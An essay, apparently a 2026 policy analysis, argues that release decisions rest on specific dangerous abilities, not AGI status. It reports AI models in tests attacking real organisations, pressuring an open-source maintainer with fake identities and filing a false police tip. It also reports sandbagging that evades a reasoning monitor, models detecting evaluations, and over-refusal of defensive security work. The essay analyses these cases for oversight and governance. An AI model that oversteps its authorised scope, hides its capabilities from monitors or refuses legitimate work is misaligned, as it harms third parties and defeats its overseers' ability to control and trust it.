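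Capability and power are separate for most abilities, but much less so for hacking and perhaps for persuading people. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July gained access that nobody had decided to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better isolation would have stopped them, and that people are responsible for the isolation. That is fair, but a system that is good at breaking into computers can use that skill to get beyond the environment its developers designed for it, which skill at proving theorems doesn't allow.

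Most of the dangers in oliviahelens's critique are specific in the same way. In her most concrete catastrophe, a malicious person with a computer uses AI to engineer a pathogen. The system wouldn't need to act on its own or be generally intelligent. Her critique is a strong argument against treating AI as an ordinary technology, but it gives little support to the idea that governments need to know which systems are AGI. She also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of building resilience, or making society better able to withstand harm from AI, could still be sound despite her objections to the rest of their essay.

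### What the two camps agreed on, and what changed by 2026

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with some of their main opponents, who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly become superintelligent. The essay used "strong AGI" to mean systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agreed that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

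So Narayanan and Kapoor do think one kind of AGI would matter enormously. They reconcile this with their earlier essay by treating strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. In their view, nobody could build it in a laboratory by making language models larger, because it would have to learn from the real world, and that would limit its pace. Their opponents, whose median forecasts for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, expected progress to speed up dramatically once AI took over AI research.

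The two camps nonetheless agreed on much of what governments should do now. Both wanted independent audits of AI systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that very rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. Governments can adopt the policies both camps support without first determining which camp is right or whether the latest model is AGI.

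In the joint essay, all the authors also predicted that AI systems could soon match or beat expert humans on existing benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, whose full release was still months away. Narayanan and Kapoor added that this would not mean the underlying jobs were easy to automate. Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with the Provider Adapter bears out the prediction about benchmarks. Epoch's finding that no model met its employee standard gives limited support to the caution about jobs.

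In a note to the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated an earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced a new nonprofit research organization, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its first listed research question is how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement.

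Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously and neglect the obstacles. Other people emphasize the obstacles and want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, and they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

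On self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. Their evaluation project, CRUX, had AI agents write research papers about AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The rejections are evidence that AI couldn't yet replace AI researchers, but weaker evidence that it wasn't speeding up their work, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, whose results are easier to check than the quality of an idea. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models, so they can also use this result as a baseline for an early warning.

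### What an answer would be worth

Decision theory offers a way to test the claim that a question is "not actionable." The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns the answer to a question first. If every possible answer would lead to the same choice, learning the answer has no value for that decision.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards to a new system. The safeguards cost 10 units and always work. Without them, the system will cause harm costing 100 units if it has a certain dangerous ability, D, and no harm otherwise. The probability that it has D is 0.3. The developer counts all of the harm as its own cost and wants the lowest expected total cost.

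If the developer releases the system without safeguards, the expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30. With safeguards, the cost is 10, so the developer should add them. More generally, safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance of D is above 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1.

Now suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the system has D. The developer would add safeguards only if the system had D, which has a 30% chance, so the expected cost would fall from 10 to 0.3 × 10 = 3. The test is worth 10 − 3 = 7.

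Suppose instead that the developer could learn whether the system is AGI, by some agreed definition, and that the chance that it is AGI is 0.4. The value of the answer depends on how strongly AGI and D are correlated.

If the link is weak, the chance of D might be 0.45 for a system that is AGI and 0.2 for one that isn't. These figures fit the overall chance of 0.3, because 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.3. The danger is more than twice as likely if the system is AGI, but both figures are above the threshold of 0.1. The developer therefore adds safeguards either way, so learning whether the system is AGI has no value.

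If the link is strong, the chance of D might be 0.675 for AGI and 0.05 otherwise, which also averages to 0.3. Learning that the system isn't AGI would now bring the chance of D below the threshold, so the developer would leave out the safeguards and accept an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5 instead of paying 10. If the system is AGI, the developer still pays 10. The expected cost is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so the answer is worth 3.

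| What the developer learns | Best choice | Expected cost | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Add safeguards | 10 | 0 |
| Whether the system has D | Add safeguards only if it has D | 3 | 7 |
| Whether it is AGI (weak link) | Add safeguards either way | 10 | 0 |
| Whether it is AGI (strong link) | Add safeguards only if it is AGI | 7 | 3 |

The AGI label matters only if it would change what the developer does. In this example it can never be worth more than a perfect test for D, because the harm depends only on D. A developer who already knows whether the system has D gains nothing by also learning whether it is AGI. The label would be worth the full 7 only if AGI and D always occurred together, so that knowing the label meant knowing whether the system had D.

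Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is "not actionable" amounts to saying that, in real decisions, the link between AGI status and the abilities that matter is weak. AI abilities are uneven, which is a good reason to think this is true of many decisions. If a system can be an expert hacker and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes, then learning that it isn't AGI is little reassurance about hacking. The label is useful only if the dangerous ability is rare among systems that fall short of AGI. That might be true of running an entire AI research program without people, which requires many different skills, but it is much less likely to be true of finding flaws in software.

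In the strong-link example, the benefit comes entirely from dropping safeguards when the system is not AGI. People who raise the alarm about AGI usually hope for the opposite, that learning a system is AGI will lead someone to take more care. This can happen when the danger seems unlikely at first. Suppose the overall chance of D is only 0.05, so the developer would normally do without safeguards and accept an expected harm of 5. If only AGI systems can have D, the chance for an AGI system is 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125, just above the threshold of 0.1. On learning that the system is AGI, the developer adds safeguards and saves 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. This happens 40% of the time, so knowing whether the system is AGI is worth 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

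Sarma and colleagues defend forecasting AGI on similar grounds. Even if governments should prepare for many possible futures, they argue, better forecasts reduce the risk of surprise and help officials decide when to revisit policies that make sense only on certain timelines. Governments don't need to wait for a forecast to make investments that would be worthwhile on every timeline.

### What the example leaves out

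The developer in the example learns whether the system is AGI, but in September 2026 the public learned only what two executives with a stake in the matter said. Suppose that, under the strong link, a company always announces AGI when it has built it and also announces it half the time when it hasn't. The company then stays silent in only 30% of cases, and the developer of the safeguards learns something useful only from that silence. Each silence saves 5, so the value of listening falls from 3 to 1.5. If the company announces AGI whether or not it has built it, listening is worth nothing. A declaration can therefore be useless even when knowing the truth would be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about declarations, and their claim is most convincing when limited to them.

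The example also assumes that the developer bears all of the harm. If other people bear 95% of it, a harm of 100 costs the developer only 5, which is less than the safeguards cost. The developer would then omit them even if it knew for certain that the system had D. The test would be worth nothing to the developer, because the result would not change its decision, but it would still be worth 7 to society if someone with the authority to require safeguards saw the result and acted on it.

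The example also contains nothing that depends directly on the AGI label. By contrast, if a contract pays one side a billion dollars when a system becomes AGI, the answer matters a great deal to both sides, even if it doesn't help anyone judge the danger.

Tests also have costs. If a perfect test for D cost 6, its net benefit would be only 1, and a free, reliable answer about AGI, worth 3 under the strong link, would be better. But no such answer is available. Testing a system for general ability would require a far wider range of tasks than testing it for one dangerous ability, so the answer about AGI is likely to cost more and be less informative.

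The timing of a test result also matters. In the main example, the developer adds safeguards by default, so a late result means only that it pays for them a little longer than necessary. Without safeguards by default, a late result can arrive after the harm. Recursive self-improvement would increase this risk if a system's abilities changed faster than testers could examine them. A government that can't rely on a prompt result has a reason to put some safeguards in place beforehand and to fund early warning.

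The most serious omission is that a system might have a dangerous ability nobody has thought of, which a test for D would not reveal. Suppose this unknown danger has the same costs and probabilities as D under the strong link, and that general precautions, such as a limited release with close monitoring, would prevent it. Knowing whether the system is AGI would then be worth 3, and a test for D might be worth nothing against this danger. Breadth itself matters here, because a system that can do almost anything people can do is more likely to surprise its makers. But separate scores on many abilities would give a better warning than a single yes or no, and testers could provide them without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

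Imperfect tests can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a test for D never gives a false alarm but misses 20% of the systems that have the ability. It comes back positive 24% of the time, and the developer then pays 10 for safeguards. In the other 76% of cases, the chance of D is 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the developer omits the safeguards. The expected cost is 2.4 for safeguards plus 0.06 × 100 = 6 for missed dangers, a total of 8.4. The test therefore saves only 1.6 compared with always paying 10 for safeguards, which is less than a perfect answer about AGI is worth under the strong link. If the test misses more than about 26% of dangerous systems, a negative result no longer justifies omitting the safeguards, and the test is worth nothing.

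A developer that relies on specific abilities instead of the AGI label needs tests that rarely miss those abilities. Weak elicitation causes such misses.

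## How release decisions are made from specific dangerous abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic both decide whether to release a model by testing it for specific dangerous abilities, under published policies. These policies set capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities, described in advance, that require the developer to add safeguards or hold a model back. No threshold mentions AGI, so the companies can apply their policies without agreeing on what the term means. They still have to establish what a model can't do, which has become harder as models have improved.

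### From a feared harm to a rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if the company can measure the ability and trace a plausible route from it to such a harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and one that people could not cause with the tools of 2021.

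This last condition keeps some serious dangers off the list. OpenAI has no thresholds for AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, or for help with nuclear weapons, and puts both in a separate category for further research. It says nobody can study the nuclear risk fully without classified information. An ability can therefore lack a threshold simply because nobody knows how to test for it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers a somewhat different set of dangers.

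| Danger | OpenAI's thresholds | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps a novice make a known weapon. Critical: helps an expert create a dangerous new one, or does all the work without people | Helps people with basic training make a weapon. Separately, replaces the rare experts needed for a new one |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | None |
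| AI research | High: worth a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Replaces the company's whole research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |
| Sabotage by the AI itself | None, under study | Has enough access, trust and skill for sabotage to be plausible |

The companies disagree about which abilities need a threshold. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, the only area in which OpenAI has given a model its top rating.

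OpenAI then tests the model at its most capable settings, with the best supporting software available. It uses a version that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. Automated tests come first, and each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI can then ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out the ability.

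A score alone doesn't settle the rating. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

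A model rated High by OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, called the Critical threshold for cyberattacks extremely high, and a model reached it 17 months later. The critique also said it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide.

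### Where AGI appears

AGI appears at the start of the Preparedness Framework, in a statement of OpenAI's mission, but is not part of the thresholds. The first version gave AGI slightly more weight. There, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was becoming more careful as its systems got closer to AGI, but offered no way to tell how close they were.

Of the current thresholds, the one for automated AI research is closest to AGI. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. For example, if a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in training resources, a year at double the pace would equal the gain from an 81-fold increase.

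Even this much narrower claim has been hard to define precisely. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept the pace unchanged. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without them, yet nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided in July that this case doesn't count, and admitted that the threshold had been hard to measure.

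### How Astra got its Critical rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Before finishing its assessment, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the evidence grew stronger over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that descriptions of those flaws had appeared in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. All 20 had become public only between June and August. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39% on the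 new test, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower.

During that test Astra also found and used two zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's makers didn't know about. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

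This is about as close to verification as claims about AI get. People can test whether an attack works, and OpenAI was reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, who could check them. Contamination can't explain the discovery of a flaw nobody had published. Deciding whether the threshold was met still took judgement, because it refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described only a few in detail. A skeptic might dispute the word "many" but would have trouble denying the ability.

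The procedure was less orderly than the framework implies. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, but continued smaller-scale work throughout. It is debatable whether this satisfied the rule about halting development. OpenAI could answer that it rated Astra Critical only on September 1, after it had put stronger safeguards in place. That is defensible, but it makes compliance depend heavily on when the company rates its own model.

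### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still be weak protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the test used prompts meant to defeat the model, but the calculation shows why OpenAI added other safeguards. Separate programs watch for misuse, and OpenAI first gave the most advanced cyber abilities to only a small group of testers.

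OpenAI also had to guard against Astra itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with detectors that need little computing power and passes suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. After the most serious type of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses.

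### Holding back a model for other reasons

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported this in September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, adding that the Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

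OpenAI's main thresholds are based on what a model can do, but the problem with GPT-6.1 was how it tended to behave. A developer needs evidence about both, because a model with modest abilities can be unsafe to release if it lies about its work, and a very able one can be acceptable if it reliably stays within its limits. OpenAI has since extended its reviews accordingly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment.

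At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the company's wider slowdown, which includes a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

Neither company needed to know whether its model was AGI. These decisions are also more credible than most company announcements about AI, because holding back a product costs money. Outsiders have more reason to ask for evidence when a developer announces that a model is safe.

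### Why it is harder to rule an ability out

Testers can show that a model has an ability by seeing it succeed. To rule an ability out, they have to show that the model would fail no matter what instructions, tools or number of attempts a real attacker might use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, therefore describes the company's test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

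The number of attempts alone can greatly affect whether a model succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in every 1,000 independent tries. Testers who try 100 times have less than a 10% chance of seeing a success, while a criminal group that tries 5,000 times will almost certainly get one. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

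Safety training can also hide an ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and a score of 80% suggests that a model may have reached the High level. Astra scored 63%, partly because it declined to answer some questions fully. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%. Whether Astra scored above or below 80% therefore depended on how OpenAI counted about 16 questions, and nobody learned how Astra would have answered them.

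Astra exceeded the warning score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level. On one, about troubleshooting virus experiments, it scored 56%, against an average of 22% for human virologists. On the fourth it scored 41%, below the 54% that marks strong expert performance. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, without concluding that it could help a novice make a weapon, and noted that laboratory studies with people might change that decision.

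OpenAI thinks that a model would have to overcome several bottlenecks to reach the Critical level for biology, including designing new pathogens. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests related to biological design, so the company concluded that the model didn't need Critical safeguards. This is a sensible way to rule out the Critical level, because testers need to find only one necessary step that the model can't do. But the model may not need to do that step itself, because the threshold concerns a model that helps an expert, and the expert might be able to do it. The argument also depends on the tests drawing out the model's best work.

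### Claude Opus 4 and what replaced the precaution

Anthropic faced this difficulty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to release a model if the model was far enough from every threshold that the existing safeguards were adequate, or if the model had passed a threshold and the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were already in place.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give significant help to someone with basic training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. As a precaution, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards while it continued its assessment. These safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. The filters covered a narrow range of topics, so most customers would rarely notice them.

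Anthropic kept the precaution but replaced the rule behind it when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new policy commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections against basic chemical and biological weapons, so for that danger much less depends on whether a particular new model has crossed the capability threshold. For more advanced abilities, Anthropic no longer lists required safeguards in advance. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months, and these must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

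Anthropic similarly changed how it deals with possible sabotage by its own models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it decided to stop relying solely on assessments of ability and committed to producing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behavior that nobody predicted.

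An argument can use evidence that a fixed test would miss. It can also rely on safeguards, so a developer who can't show that a model lacks an ability may still be able to show that few people could misuse it. But outsiders will find an argument harder to check than a test score. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and promises an outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information.

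The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. The objection has force because, under the old rule, an outsider who knew how Anthropic had assessed a model could work out which safeguards had to follow, whereas the company now judges both the danger and the response. But the old rule also depended on Anthropic's own judgement that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, which the company had been unable to make for Opus 4.

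### What a saturated test can show

A perfect score on a test of dangerous ability shows that a model is at least as able as the test requires, unless it had seen the answers. This is enough to justify safeguards, but it doesn't show how far the model's abilities extend beyond the test. A perfect score on a test for the High level therefore can't rule out that the model has reached the Critical level. For that, the developer needs harder or newer tasks, such as the recent flaws on which Astra scored 39%.

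OpenAI is replacing its biology tests for similar reasons. Two of the four tests for the High level may be saturated, and the company is considering retiring them. It is also retiring two of its three earlier tests for the Critical level and adding three that it considers more relevant. Each replacement makes the results more informative but prevents direct comparison with older models, which makes it harder to see how quickly the danger is growing.

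A near-perfect score on a test of safe behavior needs even more caution, because the test may simply have stopped finding failures. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in a web page or document. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in such attacks, estimated that 8.5% of its attacks would succeed within 15 attempts. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's figure is for single attempts. If all the attacks were equally likely to succeed and the attempts were independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, against 0.21% in OpenAI's tests. But attackers can usually try more than once, so the larger figure is a better measure of the risk they pose.

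### When the model notices the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be undergoing a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

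Bad behavior in a test can also be harder to interpret when the model recognizes the test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and it often considered whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly recognizes as fake, the result is weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The institute warned against assuming that Astra's attacks are limited in this way, because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before doing harm.

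One response is to remove the runs in which the model mentions a test and check whether the result holds. OpenAI tried this after replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks. On tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement on these tasks doesn't come entirely from spotting tests.

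The method works only if models write down their suspicions that they are being tested. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning. When OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 61% of medium-length samples, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16% and GPT-5.5 in 2%. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered an unrelated question correctly. If such a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, a developer can't safely conclude that the model hasn't noticed it.

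The most serious obstacle to ruling out dangerous abilities is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

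These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI doesn't present them as evidence that Astra has sandbagged by choice. They still weaken every conclusion that rests on a low score, including the conclusion that Astra falls short of the Critical level in biology. They don't weaken its cybersecurity rating, because a model can't fake an attack that works.

### What each mistake costs

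A developer can mistakenly treat a harmless model as dangerous, or release a dangerous one with too few safeguards. The second mistake could cause what OpenAI defines as severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the harm would cost $200 billion, precautions that cost $1 billion and halved the chance of it would be worthwhile whenever that chance would otherwise exceed 1%. Tests that can't reliably detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, will rarely justify confidence that the risk is below 1%.

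This is a strong argument for caution where safeguards are narrow and easy to apply, but caution is harder to defend as a permanent rule when safeguards are burdensome. If developers had to halt whenever they couldn't rule out the Critical level, and nobody could ever rule it out, all work on frontier models would stop. Such a rule would also fail to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. OpenAI's response in August was a reasonable compromise. It added monitoring and isolation as soon as it couldn't rule out the threshold, then spent the following weeks gathering evidence before deciding on the release.

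Precautions can also cause harm. The first version of Astra that OpenAI released would review code for flaws and help repair them, but it refused to write the demonstration attacks that defenders use to confirm a flaw is real. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. If criminals had access to an equally capable model without such limits, keeping Astra from defenders would help the attackers. The case for caution is stronger in biology, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed as quickly as flaws in software.

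More testing is worth paying for when a result could change the decision. Fresh cybersecurity tasks met that standard in August because they could either confirm the danger or suggest that Astra had memorized old flaws. Another run of a saturated test would not have met it. When a model might be sandbagging, another low score does not meet it either, because there is no good enough way to detect sandbagging. Until there is, the developer should assume that the model may have the ability and spend the money on access limits and monitoring.

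Those safeguards can't be fully verified either, since nobody can prove that no jailbreak will ever succeed. But a developer can learn from failures in a limited release and tighten the safeguards before widening access. It can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, though not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) have been published or stolen. Developers therefore need stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a service.

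Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk. It admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether either condition is met. So although uncertainty about its own model is a reason for Anthropic to add safeguards, uncertainty about its rivals leaves it with no binding commitment to wait. Amodei's pause shows that it may wait anyway. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety arguments, which would give each company better evidence about the others than their announcements do.

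## Harm from systems whose general intelligence was never established

In 2026, AI systems broke into other organizations' computers, tried to trick a software developer and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Nobody had established that any of these systems was AGI, so the cases help test the claim that risk does not depend on the AGI label. If a trusted panel had ruled before each incident on whether the system was AGI, the ruling would have prevented the harm only if it had led someone to do something that removed the cause.

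### Four break-ins during tests

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins. Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard cybersecurity test in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models also ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In its first report, in July, Anthropic named the outside partner as Irregular, an evaluation company.

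Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into another organization's systems and stopped when it recognized that the systems were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done something similar in January, after it was unable to abort its task.

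A ruling on AGI would have made little difference to the open connection. Anthropic already meant to keep the models offline, and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. An announcement that Claude was AGI might have led someone to check the network more carefully, but the testers already had a better reason to check it, because they were measuring how well Claude could break into computers.

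The models' behavior was a second cause. Anthropic found that they pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, which it calls biased reasoning. Mythos 5 behaved worst, and Anthropic partly blames its own choice between two versions of the model. It had trained one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one, which it now considers a mistake. Both versions would almost certainly have received the same verdict on AGI, so the verdict couldn't have helped Anthropic choose between them.

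### The case where a verdict might have helped

In the test that went wrong in July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

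The institute had switched off the developers' filters, and some versions of the task wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the models to leave real people alone. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and staff found out only because a general security alarm picked up traffic through an anonymity network. UK AISI also admits that it had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced."

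If an official panel had announced in early July that leading models had roughly human breadth, the institute might have reviewed a rule it had adopted for weaker ones. But there was already a more specific warning about Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government imposed export controls on the model in June over national security concerns and, even after lifting them, allowed access only to a limited group of approved organizations. Internet access stayed on anyway. The panel might also have ruled the other way, for instance under a definition that requires lasting memory, which would have given the institute a reason to keep its rule. Reviewing internet access for every new model would have worked under either ruling.

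Researchers at the institute later examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task in a simulator from just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four or more additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

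Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, but Mythos 5 did so unusually often. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replay of the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An examiner who tested Mythos 5's judgment only by asking questions would have rated it as good. Examiners who test general ability this way could credit a model with good judgment that doesn't control what it does during a long task.

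### A false tip and an unreliable alarm

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages during an automated test. When it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). It claimed to remember seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences. It had not explicitly ruled out submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

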